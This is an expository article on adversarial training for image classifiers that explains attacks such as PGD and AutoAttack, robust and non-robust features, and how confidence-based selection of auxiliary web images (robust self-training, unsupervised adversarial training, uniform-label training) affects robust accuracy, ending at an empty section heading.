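# Filtering auxiliary training data by model confidence in adversarial training

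## Adversarial training, extra data and negative transfer

Adversarial training trains a classifier to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way can label nearly every photograph in its test set correctly and still fail on copies that look identical to a person but whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to raise the classifier's error. Adversarial training uses these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, as training data. The method works, but it needs far more data than ordinary training. Researchers have therefore added photographs from the web, datasets labelled for other tasks, and images made by generative models. Some of this auxiliary data helps, but some makes the classifier worse on its primary task, the one for which robustness is wanted. A common way to separate the two is to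 check how confident a model is about each extra image, then drop, relabel or reweight the image accordingly.

### The training objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

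Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, normally the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class). S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. In most work on images, S allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most ε. When colour values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, the usual ε is 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The limit must be small enough that the correct label stays the same.

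The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the allowed range after each one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, from a random starting point. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that a short run gets close to the highest loss a gradient-based attack can find.

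The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because every update needs several extra gradient computations, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network in their CIFAR-10 experiments reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, makes that cost adjustable. It starts from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may be wrong about the clean image already, or it may be right about an image that lies within ε of the boundary between two classes. TRADES gives each failure its own term:

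$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

Plain adversarial training teaches the network to predict the correct label for the perturbed image x′. TRADES teaches it to predict the correct label for the clean image and to match that prediction on the perturbed image. The weight 1/λ on this second term controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term doesn't use the label, so it applies equally well to unlabelled images.

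### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors, so a robust accuracy means little without the name and size of the attack. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

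PGD can be a weak attack even with many steps. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops making progress. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a different loss, the raw score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that the scale of the raw scores can greatly affect PGD. For one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made the same PGD attack far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions. This matters for methods that work through confidence, because a change in training that only makes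 a model more or less confident can change its PGD score without changing its true robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

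Weaker tests have often overstated robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven worked by spoiling the attacker's gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Mądry's form of adversarial training held, with 47% accuracy under attack. Two years later, Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, and one fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.6%.

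Extra data still improved robustness under AutoAttack, the stricter test. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reported 62.5% robust accuracy for a model trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 web images by robust self-training, in which one model labels the extra images used to train another. AutoAttack lowered that to 59.5%. It also lowered the accuracy of the TRADES model, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, from 56.4% to 53.1%, so the gap stayed at about six points.

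### Why robustness needs more data

A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 can learn to resist attack on nearly all of its training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images, although clean test accuracy was around 87%. The network therefore overfits mainly in its robustness.

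They explained the gap with a simple model of data that has two classes, each a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions. The two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of √d from it, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, keeping the error at or below 1% takes on the order of ε²√d examples, once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Every learning algorithm needs at least this many, up to a factor of log d.

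The linear case shows why. The classifier adds up the coordinates, each multiplied by a weight. Weights estimated from one example are mostly noise, of size about d^(1/4) each. On a clean point the noise largely cancels in the sum, leaving a signal of about d. An attacker chooses the sign of every shift so that their effects add up, and the total damage is about ε·d·d^(1/4). Averaging over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the damage drops below the signal once n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

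This does not hold for all data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second model, with coordinates of +1 or −1, in which rounding each coordinate undoes the attack and one example is again enough. Images of handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white, so they behave somewhat like this model, and adding a rounding step helped on them. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did.

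Most of the extra examples don't need human labels. In the same Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as clean accuracy requires, given enough unlabelled examples. They then removed the labels from 531,000 additional SVHN images and replaced them with a model's predictions. Robust accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher than with the 73,000 labelled images alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

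Those images came from the right source, but a variant of the proof covers unlabelled data in which only a share α of the examples carries any signal and the rest is noise. Self-training still succeeds, but it needs 1/α times as many relevant examples as before. If one example in ten is relevant, that means ten times as many relevant examples and a hundred times as many examples in total. Irrelevant data in this model only dilutes the good data. Real images from another source can do more harm, because they contain patterns that the network may learn instead.

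### Auxiliary data and negative transfer

Auxiliary data comes in three main kinds. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but a person or a model has to decide which class, if any, each belongs to. Images labelled for other classes have reliable labels that do not fit the primary task. Generated images come from a model trained to imitate a dataset, and they can be slightly wrong in ways that are hard to see. All three are used in competitive systems. Of the three best CIFAR-10 entries that Croce and colleagues list from their leaderboard, two used additional real images and the third used a million synthetic ones.

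Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10, the most common primary dataset, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, a hand-labelled subset of a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but a hundred classes.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View.
- Places365 contains photographs of scenes, sorted into 365 kinds of place.
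- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Whether any of these harms a given task depends on what one compares. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a definition that settles this. Let T be the primary data, S the auxiliary data, A a training algorithm, and R the expected loss on the primary task. Negative transfer occurs when

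$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

that is, when the same algorithm does worse on the primary task with the auxiliary data than without it. The left side minus the right side gives the size of the harm.

Wang and colleagues compare the same algorithm with and without the auxiliary data. They reject a comparison with the best that any algorithm could achieve on the primary data alone, since that would blame the data for the algorithm's faults. Suppose a method reaches 50% robust accuracy without extra images and 52% with them, while a rival method reaches 54% without any. The extra images helped the first method, even though it is still worse than its rival. In adversarial training, a claim of negative transfer must also specify the loss, because the same auxiliary dataset can increase clean error while reducing error under attack, or the reverse.

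They attribute negative transfer mainly to a difference between the primary and auxiliary data in how images relate to labels. In the extreme case, the auxiliary labels are unrelated to the images, so there is nothing to learn from them. The amount of labelled primary data also matters. When there is very little, the baseline classifier is weak and almost any extra data can improve it, but when there is plenty, even a slightly different source may make the classifier worse. Whether a dataset is harmful therefore depends on the task, the algorithm and the amount of primary data.

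(Their own remedy belongs to a family of techniques for domain adaptation that also goes by the name of adversarial training. There, a network learns features that a second network, the discriminator, cannot use to tell auxiliary inputs from primary ones. The technique involves no perturbed images and is unrelated to the min-max training discussed here.)

Lee and Lee (2022) use the term less strictly. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* presents BiaMAT, a method that sorts auxiliary images by confidence, and applies "negative transfer" to an effect that suppresses the advantages of training on two datasets together. By this definition, a dataset can cause negative transfer and still improve the model. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 48.53% accuracy under AutoAttack without auxiliary data. Adding SVHN with its own labels lowered this to 47.44%, which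 is negative transfer in the strict sense. Adding Places365 with its own labels raised it slightly, to 48.88%, but the same images gave 49.24% with uniform labels, which assign the same probability to every class of the primary task. The margins are small, only a few tenths of a point for Places365. A filter that raises accuracy from 48.88% to 49.24% recovers a lost benefit, whereas one that corrects a case like SVHN prevents harm.

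### Robust and non-robust features

Training on photographs of scenery with uninformative labels can help a network resist attacks on pictures of frogs and trucks. The usual explanation relies on the distinction between robust and non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each image. The presence of ears or a tail is a robust feature, since no change of 8/255 per pixel can erase an ear. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs would be a non-robust feature, because it predicts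 the label but an attacker can reverse it without any visible change.

To show that ordinary networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and labelled it with that class. Nearly every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on this dataset still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

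Researchers dispute how much of the vulnerability this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, arguing that if they were, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate attacks that exploit features of the data from attacks that exploit blind spots of one trained network. They tested whether each perturbation also misled other copies of the network, trained from different random starts. Many weak perturbations did not, but most stronger ones did. They also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had used ordinary training on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. At 8/255, the resulting network had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so cleaning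 up the data evidently cannot replace training against an attack. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

The distinction between robust and non-robust features suggests two uses for auxiliary data. Images of the primary task's classes can teach a network robust features. Images of unrelated classes may share only non-robust features with the primary dataset. If so, they can still teach the network to ignore those features, but training on their own labels would lead it to learn shapes that don't help with the primary task. Lee and Lee build on this idea. They cite earlier experiments and assume that the shared non-robust features exist, since nobody can check this by eye.

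### Confidence and pseudo-labels

The easiest way to sort images into these kinds is to use an existing classifier. For any input, the classifier returns a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. If a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a photograph 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for everything else, its confidence is 0.90. A filter with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep the photograph, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would drop it or treat it differently. If the photograph had no label, "cat" could serve as its pseudo-label, which is a label that a trained model assigns and no person has checked.

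A classifier with no lynx class must still spread its probability over the classes it knows when given a photograph of a lynx, so a high probability means only that one of those classes fits much better than the others. Confidence also depends on the model. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially robust models are markedly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. A threshold chosen for an ordinary classifier may therefore reject many suitable images when a robust model scores them.

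## Ranking web images by confidence: two experiments from 2019

In 2019 two research groups independently used a classifier's confidence to pick extra training images for CIFAR-10 from the same web collection. Both ranked the images separately for each class and kept the top-ranked ones. One group added 500,000 images and gained about seven points of robust accuracy. The other group's classifier did worse with 500,000 added images than with 200,000. The collection's creators withdrew it in 2020, but the disagreement between the two results is still relevant to how far a confidence ranking can be trusted.

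### The 80 Million Tiny Images collection

*80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes a set of 79,302,017 colour images from the internet, stored at 32 by 32 pixels. They searched for 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and used each noun as a loose label for the images it returned. Nobody checked the results. CIFAR-10 is the part of the set that people did check, using strict criteria that excluded, for example, line drawings and pictures showing more than one of the object. Most of the remaining images show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues found only a weak link between search word and content, even among images whose search word also occurs in CIFAR-10.

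The automatic collection also led to the dataset's withdrawal. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported finding racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories. The creators, quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), apologised, took the dataset offline for good, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They said they could not clean it because it had 80 million images, which were so small that people often cannot recognise their content. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the accuracy of many labels is unclear because nobody sought a consensus judgement on them.

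### Robust self-training and its eleven-class selector

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier cannot reject an image, so Carmon and colleagues trained a selector with an eleventh class for everything outside the ten. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a million images drawn at random from the part of the collection whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10. They drew each batch equally from the two sources and multiplied the loss on the eleventh class by 0.1 to offset its larger number of examples.

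The selector distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from 10,000 other web images with 93.8% accuracy, which would be far too low for a simple yes-or-no filter. After removing everything close to a CIFAR-10 test image, the researchers still had 65.8 million candidates. If the selector had the same error rate on both kinds of image, about 4 million unsuitable images would pass, eight times as many as the researchers wanted in total. So they ranked the candidates by the selector's confidence, kept the top 50,000 that it assigned to each of the ten classes, and dropped the other 99%.

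Unlike a confidence threshold, such a top-k rule fixes the number of images per class and lets the lowest accepted confidence vary between classes. This keeps the classes balanced, but if the collection has few suitable images for a class, the rule still selects 50,000 by going further down the ranking. That seems to have happened with "frog" and "deer", where many of the selected images showed neither animal. The group estimated that 90 to 95% of the whole set was relevant. It did not change the selector, partly because some irrelevant data made the test more realistic.

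The rest of the method has two steps. A different classifier, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone and 96.0% accurate on clean test images, gives each selected image a pseudo-label. A new network then trains on both datasets with the TRADES loss, here written L:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

The first sum runs over the n labelled images and the second over the m extra images with their pseudo-labels. The group set the weight w indirectly, by filling each batch with 128 images from CIFAR-10 and 128 from the web. The web set was ten times as large, so each of its images counted a tenth as much as a CIFAR-10 image, which made the effective weight 0.1.

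The resulting network reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 55.4% for the published TRADES model, under a PGD attack that the group had tuned to do the most damage to its own network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Because the published model has a slightly different architecture, the group also trained its own network without the web images. With the group's usual settings, that network reached 50.8%, because robust accuracy declined late in training. With the TRADES settings and training stopped at the best point, it reached 54.1%. The web images added at least seven points over each of these baselines.

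Almost all of the benefit was in robustness. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and left robust accuracy at zero. The method also matched the robust accuracy of the best fully labelled training when only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images had labels and the rest of the dataset was treated as unlabelled.

The number of web images mattered more. A random fifth of them (100,000) gave about half of the full gain. With only 40,000, the network did worse than the published TRADES model. The group suspected that this came from its training settings rather than negative transfer, because the settings suited a large extra dataset and had already caused overfitting without extra data. A strict test of negative transfer would compare the 40,000-image network with the 50.8% baseline instead of the published model.

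### Mixing in irrelevant images

To find out how much the selection mattered, Carmon and colleagues replaced some of their chosen images with random images from the collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. They made a series of these mixtures, each with 500,000 images, and trained a smaller network on each. Without any web images, this network had 52.1% robust accuracy.

Under adversarial training, robust accuracy rose steadily with the share of relevant images. When none were relevant, the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy did not fall below the baseline. It improved noticeably when 50% were relevant, and at about 80% it came close to the result with the unmixed set.

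The group ran the same test with stability training, which perturbs the images with random noise instead of an attack. At test time the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The votes also determine a perturbation size below which no attack can change that answer. Stability training was more sensitive to the web images than adversarial training, so images that are harmless to one method can harm the other. Its guaranteed accuracy fell below the baseline when the web images were all irrelevant, and also when only 20% were relevant.

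Because every mixture had the same size, a larger irrelevant share also meant fewer relevant images. The results therefore show whether a mixture is better than no extra data, but not whether filtering out its irrelevant images and training on the smaller remainder would be better than keeping them. The test was also limited to images from a single collection, although Lee and Lee later reran the method on subsets of ImageNet.

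### Why the data requirement grows with 1/α²

Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model of the previous section, self-training needs 1/α² times as much unlabelled data when only a fraction α of it is relevant.

Write μ and −μ for the two class centres and, for simplicity, let every coordinate of μ be 1. A relevant example is x = yμ + z, where y is its class, +1 or −1, and z is the noise, of size d^(1/4) in each coordinate. An irrelevant example is noise alone, x = z. A weak classifier, trained on the few labelled examples, assigns every unlabelled example a pseudo-label ỹ, and the final linear classifier uses the average of ỹx over all N unlabelled examples as its weights:

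$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{y}_i x_i = \alpha\gamma\,\mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{y}_i z_i$$

Here γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels among the relevant examples minus the share of wrong ones. It depends on the weak classifier, not on α. If a third of these pseudo-labels are wrong, γ is 1/3.

Irrelevant data shrinks the signal in each weight but not the noise. The signal contributes αγ, because only the relevant examples carry it. The noise contributes about d^(1/4)/√N regardless of α, because irrelevant examples are just as noisy as relevant ones. The pseudo-labels depend on the noise along one direction, but this changes little when there are many dimensions.

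On a clean test point the signal adds up to about αγd over the d coordinates. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε lowers this sum by ε times the total size of the weights, which is at most about εd(αγ + d^(1/4)/√N). The classifier withstands the attack when the signal is larger:

$$\alpha\gamma > \varepsilon\Big(\alpha\gamma + \frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{N}}\Big) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N > \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{2}\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\alpha^{2}\gamma^{2}}$$

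Halving the share of relevant examples halves the signal. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, the noise must also halve, which takes four times as many examples because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of their number. Carmon and colleagues also prove that self-training cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor.

N mixed examples are worth about α²N clean ones, where α is the fraction that are relevant. So 500,000 images would be worth 320,000 if 80% were relevant and 125,000 if 50% were. Since 100,000 web images brought half of the full gain, the model predicts slightly less than the full gain at 80% and a little over half of it at 50%. This fits the experiment reasonably well, given that real images are very different from the model's two Gaussians.

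The formula also gives a rule of thumb for filters. Suppose a filter removes every irrelevant example but keeps only a share r of the relevant ones. The remaining data is equivalent to αrN clean examples, compared with α²N for the unfiltered data, so filtering helps as long as r is larger than α. When one image in ten is relevant, the filter can discard nearly 90% of the relevant images and still help. When nine in ten are relevant, it must discard less than 10% of them. This assumes that the filter keeps a random sample of the relevant images, but a confidence filter tends to keep the ones that are already easy for the classifier.

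Carmon and colleagues note that the conclusions change little if the irrelevant examples have their own centre, as long as it is nearly perpendicular to μ. The model does not include photographs that look enough like frogs to be labelled as frogs but differ from them systematically.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) started from the same split of the error as TRADES. Most failures under attack come from predictions that the attack changes, and unlabelled images can help reduce these.

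Their method has two versions. With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels, and the network learns to predict them under attack. This is nearly the same as robust self-training, except that it uses Mądry's loss instead of TRADES. With online targets, the network learns to make its prediction on the attacked image match its current prediction on the clean one. A trivial solution to the online version is to give all ten classes equal probability on every extra image. In some runs, training reached this solution and test accuracy stayed close to guessing. To prevent this, the group held the target predictions constant during each update or also used pseudo-labels. Combining the two versions, as UAT++, worked best, and the group used UAT++ on the web images.

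The group first kept only images whose search term was the name of a CIFAR-10 class or of something within that class, such as a breed of dog. This left about 2 million images, of which a million came from searches for dogs and only 50,000 from searches for deer or frogs. The group also removed near-duplicates of test images. An earlier version of the experiments had removed only exact copies, which made its robust accuracies 0.5 to 2 points too high.

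A ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.0% clean accuracy then scored each remaining image by the probability it assigned to the class of the image's search term. From the images that scored at least 0.5, the group took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class, for totals of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000. In the largest set, some classes had too few images that met the threshold, so the group filled the gaps with random duplicates.

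It measured robust accuracy with two attacks at 8/255. The weaker was a 20-step gradient attack from earlier work. The stronger, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts per class, and keeps the most damaging result. All four networks below have 34 layers.

| Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step attack (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
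| 100,000 | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |

Under the weaker 20-step attack, all three sets seem to help, and even the largest, with 500,000 images, beats TRADES by almost a point. Under MultiTargeted, the smallest set adds nothing measurable, the middle one adds 0.77 points, and the largest falls 3.59 points below TRADES. Someone using only the 20-step attack would have concluded that adding 500,000 images was better than adding none, though the loss of more than six points in clean accuracy would still have been a warning.

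The table does not quite settle whether this is negative transfer, because TRADES is a different algorithm and the group did not report UAT++ on CIFAR-10 alone. Its own run of plain adversarial training without extra images scored 47.10% under MultiTargeted, slightly below the network with 500,000. The comparison between set sizes is cleaner because each set contains the smaller ones and the training method is the same. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy by 4.36 points and clean accuracy by 7.51 points. Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to a larger share of images from outside the ten classes, but they did not test that explanation.

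Deeper networks improved the final result more than the extra images did. With the 200,000-image set, going from 34 to 106 layers raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.35% to 56.30%. The higher figure proved reliable, as Croce and Hein measured 56.03% for the released model with AutoAttack.

### Training on wrong labels

A low-confidence image may show a CIFAR-10 class but carry the wrong pseudo-label, or it may show none of the ten classes, so that no label would be right. Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels separately, using only images from CIFAR-10 itself.

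They trained the labelling classifier on 20,000 images. Of another 20,000, they kept the true labels of 4,000 and treated the other 16,000 as unlabelled. In one series of experiments, they replaced a growing share of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes. In the other, they trained the labelling classifier on fewer and fewer images, down to 500, at which point it was wrong 48% of the time. These errors are more realistic than random ones because a weak classifier repeats the same mistakes.

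Robust accuracy hardly changed until about a fifth of the labels were wrong. With random errors in half of the labels, it fell by less than ten points, and the network still beat the best method that didn't use the unlabelled images by 8.0 points. When a weak classifier mislabelled 48% of the images, the advantage was 6.3 points. Under ordinary training, clean accuracy fell much faster, by almost 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of classifier errors.

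The group's explanation is that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction steady under attack, and an image can do this even if its label is wrong. But the group used the weaker 20-step attack here, and the comparison methods had only 4,000 labelled images to learn from. A network that already has all 50,000 labels might be less tolerant of wrong ones.

Another experiment in the same setting measured the effect of the unlabelled images' source. With 4,000 labelled images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, robust accuracy was 54.1% when the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 and 48.6% when they came from the 200,000-image web set. The ranked web images therefore gave accuracy 5.5 points lower than CIFAR-10 images, but still 16.2 points higher than TRADES on the labelled images alone. Results like these led the group to suspect that images from a different source do more damage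 than wrong labels. If that is right, a confidence filter helps mainly by removing images that belong to no class, and correcting pseudo-labels is secondary.

### Two sets of 500,000 images

Both groups selected the 50,000 images per class they considered best from the same collection. Robust accuracy was 59.5% under AutoAttack with one set and 49.0% under MultiTargeted with the other, but the procedures differed in many ways.

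| | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 65.8 million, any search term | about 2 million, matching search terms only |
| Scoring classifier | ten classes plus "none of these" | ten classes |
| Lowest confidence allowed | no limit | 0.5 |
| Classes with too few images | further down the ranking | random duplicates |
| Loss | TRADES | UAT++ |
| Images per step (CIFAR-10 + web) | 128 + 128 | 512 + 4,096 |
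| Network | 28 layers, width 10 | 34 layers, width 8 |

Later work makes the eleventh class a less likely explanation for the difference, although only the successful selector had one. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, built new sets from the same collection with an ordinary ten-class classifier and no search terms, again taking the top images of each class. They used the fixed-target version of unsupervised adversarial training and measured robust accuracy with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. Robust accuracy was 50.80% without web images and 58.41% with the original set from robust self-training. The new sets gave 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Evidently, a ten-class ranking can produce a very useful set of 500,000 images.

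They took the small drop at a million images as a sign that quality had begun to decline. But the drop is only 0.23 points, no more than the variation they found between repeated runs of the same training. The more informative result is that using twice as many images, from further down the ranking, did no visible harm.

The search terms could explain the difference because they limited the number of candidates. Without them, the classifier chose the top 50,000 deer from tens of millions of candidates. With them, it had only about 50,000 candidates from searches for deer or frogs, so there was little to rank. The selection included every image with confidence above 0.5 and used duplicates to make up the shortfall.

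Differences in training are another possible explanation. The weight of the web images is probably not the cause, because both groups gave the two sources equal total weight. But the batch sizes and step counts imply that Carmon's network trained on each web image about ten times, and Uesato's at least 180 times. Uesato's networks also lacked the capacity to fit the larger sets well, and had low robust accuracy even on their training images. The group therefore tried deeper networks, but reported their results only for the 200,000-image set.

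The attack used during training may also have affected the results. Uesato and colleagues generated their training examples using a loss based on the difference between raw class scores, as in the CW attack, instead of cross-entropy. When Gowal and colleagues compared the two losses in plain adversarial training with web images, both networks had about 61.5% accuracy under a 40-step attack. Under the stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell to 55.18% for the network trained on score differences and 58.41% for the one trained on cross-entropy. This could explain some of the gap between the two attack columns in Uesato's results. It does not explain why 500,000 images did worse than 200,000, since all of those networks trained against the same attack.

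None of the three groups used the same training recipe on both 2019 sets, so no experiment isolates the cause. The shortage of candidates in some classes is the explanation that best fits the evidence, but it is still a conjecture.

Gowal and colleagues also varied the weight of the web images, using the set from robust self-training. Raising the images' share of each batch from half to 70% added 0.95 points. This share gives each image an effective weight of about 0.23, compared with 0.1 in the original method. The benefit gradually disappeared as the balance shifted towards CIFAR-10. A weight of 0.1 was therefore too low to get the full benefit of well-chosen images. Both 2019 methods also discarded every image below the cut-off, more than 99% of the collection, although such images can still contribute to robustness if they have uniform labels instead of a guessed class.

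## Training on unrelated images with uniform labels

A photograph of a kitchen fits none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a good selector would discard it. Out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT) keeps such images and gives each one a uniform label. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and Lee later led the work on BiaMAT. On CIFAR-10, OAT raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by a little under two points, using images chosen because they seemed to show none of the ten classes.

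### The loss and the uniform label

OAT adds a second adversarial term to the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, \tilde{x}+\delta, t_{\text{unif}})\Big]$$

The first term is adversarial training on the primary dataset. In the second, x̃ is an unrelated image and t_unif is the uniform label (1/c, …, 1/c), where c is the number of primary classes. The weight α sets how much the unrelated images count. If the network gives class j the probability p_j, the cross-entropy with the uniform label is

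$$L(\theta, \tilde{x}, t_{\text{unif}}) = -\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \log p_j(\tilde{x})$$

With uniform labels, the loss on an unrelated image, such as a photo of a kitchen, is lowest when the network gives each of the c classes probability 1/c. It rises when the network favours some classes over others. The attacker therefore tries to make the network confident about the image, and training teaches the network to keep its predictions close to uniform despite the attack.

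The uniform label is also the expectation of a label assigned at random, as Lee and Lee describe it. For a fixed input, the loss averaged over all ten possible labels equals the loss with the uniform label. A batch is too small for random labels to average out, so using the uniform label directly removes a source of noise.

Half of every batch comes from the primary dataset and half from the unrelated images. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used 64 of each and set α to 1. The baseline used 128 CIFAR-10 images per batch for the same number of steps, so OAT replaced half the primary images with unrelated ones and needed no more computation.

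Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had earlier used uniform labels to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). They fine-tuned ordinary classifiers, without any adversarial attack, to give uniform predictions on unrelated images. Low confidence then became a better sign that an input came from outside the training classes. A detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images wrongly flagged 34.9% of CIFAR-10 test images before this training and 9.5% after it. The variety of the unrelated images mattered more than their number, since a random 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as the full collection, while training images with added noise did not teach the classifier to detect other kinds of unfamiliar input.

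### How the uniform label weakens non-robust features

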